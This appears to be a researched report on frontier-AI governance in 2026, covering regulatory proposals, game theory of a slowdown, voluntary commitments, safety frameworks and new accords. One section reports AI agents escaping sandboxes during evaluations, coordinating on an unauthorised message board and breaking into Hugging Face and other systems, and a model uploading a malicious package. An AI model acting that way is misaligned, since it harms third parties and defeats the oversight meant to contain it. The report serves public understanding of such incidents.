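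Other company heads preferred Hassabis's version. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block among its supporters. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, says the White House was reportedly reviewing a plan on the same template within three days. Amodei's version was received less warmly. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the US state offices that issue driving licences and are known for slow service. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

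### The Security Council

France brought the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to these risks. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains that France considers AI a matter of international peace and security because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get.

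Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them safe and under control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common standards to measure capabilities and risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities. Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of incidents that matter to global security.

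In Evian, Amodei had spoken of isolating China, but in New York, with a Chinese ambassador at the table, he asked for agreements that would include it. The two requests are compatible, because a government can refuse to sell a rival its best models and still agree with that rival to ban engineered plagues. He may still have been adjusting his message to the audience.

Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. He instead thought the greatest danger was the imbalance between those who have powerful AI and those who don't. He wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and he wanted wider use of open-source tools. Hassabis did not brief the Council.

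The governments' replies differed more than the companies' requests. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives were right that the world could not leave the problem to them. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. France compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, warned against technological cliques that force other countries to take sides, and urged governments to promote open-source models.

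Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any new global structure and said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that he had told the Council much the same a year earlier. But the Trump administration seems to object mainly to coordination in bodies it doesn't lead. In Evian, American officials had discussed a US-led effort on global standards, and the visit by Xi Jinping that produced the US–China incident channel began the day Kratsios spoke.

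### Fear of the technology

The simplest explanation is that the executives mean what they say. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and that governments should regulate it. He had no AI product to protect then. Many people who build the models share the worry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) names Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

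Critics call this "doom marketing", because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic had suggested a global slowdown only days after filing confidentially to go public, at a valuation of $965 billion. But alarming the authorities can also hurt a company's business. Two days after Amodei published his June essay on policy, the government's order took his company's best models off the market.

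The summer's incidents made the fear more concrete. In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI agents escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days, or roughly one every 25 seconds. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a public library of software. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

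Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions, but judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

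These events help to explain how the executives' requests changed. In June, Altman's forum was about testing and analysis. By September, both he and Amodei were asking for incident reporting, and Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, had been broken into, wanted the agents' full records. The events can't explain what the executives said in Evian, a month before the break-in, when the more immediate concern was what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to software.

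Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, agrees that the danger is real but rejects the companies' claim that they can't slow down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he told the Council. He said the race results from the companies' own choices.

### When is a promise enough?

Whether Bengio is right depends on how much a company gains by releasing a model while its rival waits. Suppose companies A and B have each finished a model and must choose between three more months of safety work and an immediate release. If both wait, each gets 4, counting profit and the value of avoiding a disaster. If both release, each gets 1. If only one waits, it loses its customers and gets 0, while its rival gets *g*. The table shows A's result first.

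| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 0, *g* |
| A releases | *g*, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose *g* is 3, perhaps because customers would come back to the slower company once it had a safer product. A then does best by waiting if B waits (4 against 3) and by releasing if B releases (1 against 0). Neither company wants to cheat, so each only needs to be confident that the other will wait. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 4*p* and releasing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so waiting is better when *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A public promise might give both companies enough confidence to wait, and outside inspectors who could confirm that both are waiting almost certainly would.

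Now let *g* be 6, because the first company to release captures most of the market. As in the example of an American and Chinese pause, each side does better by not holding back, whatever the other does, so both companies release and get 1 instead of 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Perfect information doesn't help, since learning that B will wait makes releasing more attractive, but a penalty does. If a regulator takes more than 2 from any company that releases early, releasing gets a company less than 4 when the other waits and less than 0 when the other releases. Each company then prefers to wait, even if it distrusts the other.

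Hassabis's proposed voluntary reviews could work in the assurance game but would be weak in the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's proposed power to block a release works in both, because a company can't profit from a model it isn't allowed to sell. A fine as small as South Korea's would change little in either game.

Nobody knows the real value of *g*, and it probably differs between companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Companies that have borrowed and built on that scale need revenue soon, which raises *g*. There are also more than two competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might trust one another completely and still worry about Meta, or about the Chinese developer Moonshot. Even a sincere executive therefore has a reason to prefer a law to a promise, and an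 American executive has a reason to want that law to apply internationally.

### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that want to reassure each other also face a legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back a product closely resembles such an agreement. A good cause isn't a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that price competition would endanger the public. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the problem in June, after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

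On 18 September, five days before the Council met, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are thin evidence of one. American courts have also held since 1961 that competitors may jointly lobby the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition between them.

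Two companies that privately agree to delay their models risk a lawsuit, but they face much less risk if they ask Congress to delay everybody's models. This difference alone may explain some of the companies' enthusiasm for regulation.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, but Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its questions opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies that discuss how long to test models are also discussing when to release them, and they could use these meetings to fix prices or keep out a newcomer. Written guidance could allow companies to exchange test results and security warnings but not to discuss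 release dates. This would help if the companies are in an assurance game, but would do little if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### One rulebook and a predictable government

Companies also have a commercial reason to want common rules. Deadlines for reporting the same accident already differ from place to place, and each new law can add another. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) explains the Evian requests mainly by the companies' wish to keep the advantages of a single large market, which they lose if countries regulate differently. It recommends that governments accept the offer only if civil society has a place in the process and the standards are actually enforced. Its example is the G7's task force on money laundering, whose standards are effective because markets avoid countries that ignore them.

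OpenAI says it wants a single rulebook. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, praises "reverse federalism", in which states such as California, New York and Illinois pass similar laws that prepare the way for a national standard. He also said after the Evian lunch that standards could help secure continued access to frontier models. Foreign customers had just seen the US government switch off Anthropic's models without notice. An agreed standard would give them some idea of the requirements a model must meet to stay available.

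Rules would give the companies predictability. The US government intervened twice that summer, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and had no settled procedure for either. A company can plan around a strict test if it knows the test in advance. But Amodei's essay came out before the order against his company, so a wish for predictability prompted by that order can't have been his original motive.

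The companies' wish for a single rulebook also doesn't explain how strict they want it to be. A weak rulebook would give them the same uniformity as a strict one and would cost less to follow.

### Barriers to rivals

Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the firms they are meant to govern. The argument here is that rules favor large companies because they can afford lawyers, security teams and months of testing that small companies can't. *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner*, makes this argument in its headline, which describes Amodei's fears as "conveniently" crushing his competition.

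Hassabis's proposal would exempt every model below the frontier, so a start-up with a small medical chatbot would have no new duties. Even at the frontier, a review would cost little compared with training a model. The companies with reason to worry are those about to reach the frontier, such as Mistral, and those that release open models, which they can't recall if a tester later finds a fault.

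Companies could also capture a regulator by shaping its tests. Hassabis's proposed body would get most of its money from industry and would at first write its evaluations in consultation with the leading laboratories. Suppose the laboratories persuade it that a safe model must run only on a company's own servers, where staff can monitor how people use it. That requirement is defensible on safety grounds, but it would also ban open competitors. The proposal offers some protection by putting independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, and by having the body develop its own secret tests over time.

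Each executive's request fits his business. Altman sells to hundreds of millions of people and asks for broad access. Delangue hosts open models and asks for openness. Mensch sells AI as a way for Europe to be independent of American AI, and he warns about American standards. This doesn't make any of them wrong, but governments should expect to hear the same requests whether or not the reasons for them are sound.

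### Where the money went

Lobbying and election spending are a better guide to companies' motives than speeches, because they cost money and concern particular bills. Not all the big companies backed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as we would expect them to if they simply wanted rules to keep rivals out.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed it. The law reserves its heaviest duties for large developers, so it burdens them more than new entrants. Anthropic already published the kind of safety framework the law requires, so complying added little burden. OpenAI asked California's governor to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine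 the bill and of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to go after critics.

The election money is more lopsided. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

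Meta has opposed rules more consistently than any other large developer. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and later that year it put tens of millions of dollars into its own political committees to support candidates friendly to the industry. Its chief scientist nevertheless signed *Pacing the Frontier* a year later.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups, so its opposition fits the fear that rules burden small firms. Meta and Brockman are harder to fit into the capture theory, because they had the least to fear from barriers to entry and still spent money opposing rules. The wish for a single rulebook explains more of OpenAI's behavior than the capture theory does. In March 2025, the company asked the White House to override state laws. In 2026, with no national law expected soon, it announced its support for compulsory national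 safety requirements and for four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on AI-enabled biological threats. This is a real change from Altman's "disastrous" remark the year before, though supporting a bill is easier than complying with it.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's announcement on 30 November 2026 is the clearest test of whether AI companies act on what they say. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research.

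The delay supports Bengio's claim that a company can slow down if it chooses. Anthropic also gives something up by delaying, which makes the delay more believable than a signature on a statement. But smaller-scale research continues, six weeks is short, and Anthropic had the highest-ranked public model of the month, so it was in a strong position to wait. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay the company would have needed anyway.

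The delay also does little to reduce the danger while other companies carry on. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If OpenAI or Google also delayed training in response, that would suggest the companies are in something like the assurance game, where one company's restraint makes the next one's easier. If they use the six weeks to catch up, Amodei will have a better argument for compulsory rules and less reason to delay again.

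## Did companies keep the promises they made in 2023 and 2024?

No promise required Anthropic to delay its next model in November 2026. Most of what AI companies have promised governments comes from three texts from 2023 and 2024. All three are voluntary, so no court or regulator can enforce them as such. Outside researchers have done most of the work of checking whether companies kept their promises.

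| | White House commitments | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | October 2023 | May 2024 |
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | No signatories; 19 organisations filed the first reports | 16 at first, 20 by early 2025 |
| Main promises | Test models adversarially, share information about dangers, protect model weights, label AI-generated images and sound | Manage risks, protect data, work on technical standards, report publicly | Publish a safety framework, set limits on severe risk, stop if a model can't stay within them |
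| What outsiders can check | Public reports on models; the other seven promises require no disclosure | Companies' own reports, which the OECD publishes | The published frameworks |

The White House commitments at first applied only to models more powerful than the best of the time, such as GPT-4, so a company whose new models were no more powerful than those had promised nothing about them. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. The signatories intended to keep the commitments until laws covered the same issues.

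Companies did not sign the Hiroshima code in this way, so the G7 asked the OECD to work out how to monitor its use. In February 2025, the OECD launched a common format for companies to report how they manage risk. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that promised to take part. Seven are Japanese, and Meta is not included. The OECD published the first reports in April 2025, and by March 2026 it was preparing a streamlined second version of the format. A common format makes companies easier to compare, as the law blog Inside Global Tech (2025) points out, but each company still reports on itself.

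The Seoul commitments are the strongest. Each company that signed them promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the model's risks below the limits it has set.

Four leading developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 report that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised.

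### Scores for the White House commitments

The most thorough check is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 signatories on them. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. A little of that gap comes from the scoring method, which gave companies points for sharing information if they were members. Amazon got two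 of its 20 points that way.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Adversarial testing | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the study reports two scores for Palantir on weight security, zero in its abstract and full marks in its detailed results.

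The top score is inflated because companies whose main models don't produce images or sound got full marks for labelling such content. The eight companies whose main models do produce it averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. The automatic points matter most for companies near the bottom. A company with 11 points out of 30, four of them automatic, scores 37%, but would score 27% (7 out of 26) without them.

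Companies did best where a promise matched their commercial interest. All 16 had described what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing arrangement for sharing non-public safety information with the US government. Wang and colleagues can't tell how much any company changed because of its promise, and they suspect the early signatories scored well because their practices already fitted what they promised.

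Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%. If each had awarded points at random to 53% of the questions, they would have agreed about half the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50), so their agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. They settled the remaining answers by discussion. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. It is hard to say, for example, when a company has kept a promise to "advance privacy".

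### One promise, point by point

The commitment on model weights is more precise than most. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without its owner's safeguards, so the companies promised three kinds of protection. The table gives the test for each and the results for Amazon and Anthropic.

| Promise | What earned the point | Amazon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep weights in a secure environment | Controls that protect the weights themselves; general cloud security doesn't count | 1 | 1 |
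| Run a programme to detect insider threats | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services | 0 | 1 |
| Limit access to staff who need it | Limits on access to weights; limits on code or data don't count | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 33% | 67% |

Amazon earned one point for describing how it secures weights on its cloud service. The researchers found nothing from Amazon about insider threats to its Nova models or about which staff can access their weights. Anthropic earned the second point because its safety policy mentioned an insider risk programme. It missed the third because the policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically apply them to weights.

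That zero may be too harsh. In October 2024, Anthropic had also published plans to grant only temporary access to model weights, with as few permissions as possible, and said that many of its planned security measures were already in place. A more generous scorer might have given the point, which would have tied Anthropic with OpenAI for first place.

A low score can therefore mean that a company does nothing, or that it does something without disclosing it. Secrecy about security is sometimes sensible, since a detailed account of who can access the weights would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but reply that at least one company published enough for each of the three points.

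A high score can also be misleading, because a company can publish a policy without following it. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged these lapses harmless, and they probably were, but outsiders learned of them only because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

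### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frontier safety frameworks. By March, 12 of the 20 had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that more than half of the known frameworks date from 2025, so most must have come out close to the deadline.

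Progress stopped after the deadline, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed 12 companies in December 2025. Six signatories had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full framework in June 2026.

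By the simplest test, 60% of the signatories kept their promise to publish. They did much worse on their promise to set limits on severe risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them, so an outsider can't tell when a model has exceeded the company's limits.

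Companies also hedged their passages on pausing development with phrases such as "may consider". Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and most described no executive in charge of risk.

Nobody in Seoul promised to match the nuclear industry, which has had decades to develop its methods, so an 18% score doesn't mean that a company has broken 82% of its promises. A fairer benchmark is what other AI companies already do. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best practices across the 12 documents would score 54%, three times the median.

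### The latest ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices more broadly. For the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic received a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. No company scored above C− for its plans to keep very capable AI under control.

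These grades depend heavily on the judges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members are well known for their worries about advanced AI. Four of the nine companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the survey, so the panel had less information about them.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. It argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a better check than a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This objection is reasonable for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, since Meta had also released open models and did publish one.

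OpenAI's result shows what ratings can miss. The panel stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The panel had seen part of the problem and had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before its staff used them widely, but a rating based on documents could not have found the gap in the monitoring.

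### How the frameworks changed

Most frameworks allow companies to revise them, and the biggest developers have done so repeatedly. Some revisions added protections. For example, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation and the risks of models that only its own staff use. Others loosened commitments, mainly about what a company will do if its rivals are less careful.

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and reduced the number of risk levels to two (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its usage rules to concentrate on harms that are severe, measurable and either sudden or irreversible. It also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released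 a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A respectable argument for this clause is that OpenAI prevents little harm by holding back a better-protected model if criminals can already use a rival's unprotected one. OpenAI also promised to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to stay more protective than the rival. But suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10 and OpenAI's are at 9. If a careless rival releases a similar model at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 under the clause. If other developers have similar clauses, the least careful company roughly determines how careful they all are.

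Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the best-known pledge to stop. It described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that the risk was low but didn't prove that it was high.
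- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had been slow.
- One company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to put in place alone. Protecting weights from the most capable states, for instance, would probably need help from national security agencies.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought. From the policy's second version in 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger level without equivalent ones. They add that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. It now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk of its models. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that an honest statement of what Anthropic will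 do is better than a pledge it was unlikely to honour.

They also describe a bad incentive in the old policy. Crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had a reason not to find that a model had crossed one. The timing of the policy change makes this a practical concern. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had not ignored the danger, since it had been publishing reports in the meantime on the risk of sabotage by its models, but it no longer had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the danger.

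Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with the promise it made in Seoul. Under the policy, it could publish a report concluding that the risk from AI is unacceptably high, explain that stopping alone would not help, and continue developing and deploying models. In 2024 it told governments that it would not develop or deploy a model in that situation. Nobody has shown that Anthropic has released such a model, so it has withdrawn the promise rather than acted against it. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause.

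OpenAI's actions later in 2026 complicate the story. On 7 August it concluded that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had already stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. This is how a safety framework is supposed to work, though the break-in at Hugging Face had also given OpenAI a strong reason to act. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting its framework again because models were approaching the framework's highest danger levels.

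Nine months after giving up its pledge to pause, Anthropic delayed the release of a model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news. A company's published promises and its behaviour can evidently move in opposite directions, which is another reason to be careful with scores based on documents.

### A path to law, or a substitute for it?

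Anthropic argues that voluntary frameworks made legislation easier, and the laws support this claim. California, New York and the EU now require frontier developers to write frameworks much like the ones companies had created voluntarily. Legislators could copy a procedure that several companies already used, and those companies would have had difficulty arguing that it was impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published separate documents to show how they comply.

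But California turned only part of the promise into law, because each company decides whether its framework includes a pledge to stop. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework. Companies can also put what the law requires in one document and their more ambitious promises in another. OpenAI (2026) keeps the practices that go beyond its legal duties in the Preparedness Framework, where it can still change them as it likes.

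Critics counter that promises let governments put off legislating. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. When Computer Weekly asked the British government in May 2024 when it would push for mandatory commitments, the science department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The White House commitments were meant to apply until laws were passed, but more than three years later Congress hasn't passed one for frontier models. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that without regulation, competition overrides safety.

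It is hard to show that the promises caused the delay. The EU finished its AI Act while many of the same companies were making the same pledges, so promises don't stop a legislature that wants to act. In the United States, the change of president in 2025 and the fear of losing to China explain the lack of a federal law at least as well as the promises do. The British reply is better evidence, because officials pointed to promises when asked about rules.

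Anthropic's own explanation for dropping its pledge supports the case for a law that also binds its rivals, whatever caused the delay. Williams and Freund concluded in March 2026 that Anthropic was lobbying less for stronger regulation than its own argument implied it should. Amodei proposed principles for such a law in the November essay that announced the delay.

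## What did governments and companies sign together in 2026?

Between 21 September and 4 December 2026, political leaders and AI companies signed or backed four voluntary texts about frontier AI. Twenty-two leaders published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, with no companies involved. President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nine governments and at least nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. Several companies then backed the Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that promotes transatlantic dialogue, drafted after a meeting with King Charles III.

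In Seoul in 2024, companies had already promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within limits they set themselves. The new texts are an advance only where they add to that promise, for example with outside checks or dates.

### What governments asked for

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control on 21 September, as leaders gathered at the UN. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026) lists the president of the European Commission and leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

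The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and should give evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
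3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The word "mandatory" appears in a request that companies write protocols, and no leader promised a law, so it is weaker than it looks. Eight of the 20 countries are in the EU, where the AI Act already requires developers to evaluate the most capable models, but a legal duty to test would be new for Kenya or Australia.

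France, Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, the United States and China had not signed the Call when it launched. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* warned against reading a missing signature as opposition. Seven weeks later France, Britain and Japan signed the Paris Declaration, which cites the Call with approval, so the warning was right in their cases.

In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's policy director responded to the Call by asking for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. The Call does not include such limits.

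### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Some reports give Musk's company as xAI and others as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The text is two pages long, including the signatures.

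Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
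3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, but those checks depend on accounting standards, which define what correct accounts look like. The accord has no equivalent for AI. Suppose a company's own rule is that its filter must block 90% of requests for help with nerve agents. An auditor who finds that the filter blocks 92% will report that the control works, and may never have to assess whether 90% is good enough.

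The protection also depends on how independent the layers are. Suppose the internal controls miss 20 out of 100 dangerous behaviours and the internal team catches half of those, leaving 10. If an outside auditor runs separate tests and catches half of the rest, five remain. But an auditor who only reads the internal team's reports will find nothing that the team missed, so all 10 remain. This is why the leaders behind the Call asked for "sufficient access" for evaluators. Mascellino's account of the accord includes no such condition.

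The auditor's findings go to the company's board. Directors have good reasons to take them seriously, since they can replace the chief executive and may face lawsuits if they ignore a warning. But the public and the government would learn of a failure only if the company disclosed it or another rule required it to.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

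A moral obligation to this president may still carry some weight, because the companies have seen that his administration can hurt them. In June it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its newest models. Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that in October the task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Such pressure can work faster than a regulator, but companies can't tell in advance what will count as a failure, and outsiders can't tell whether the administration treats all companies alike.

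### Who signed in Paris?

On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

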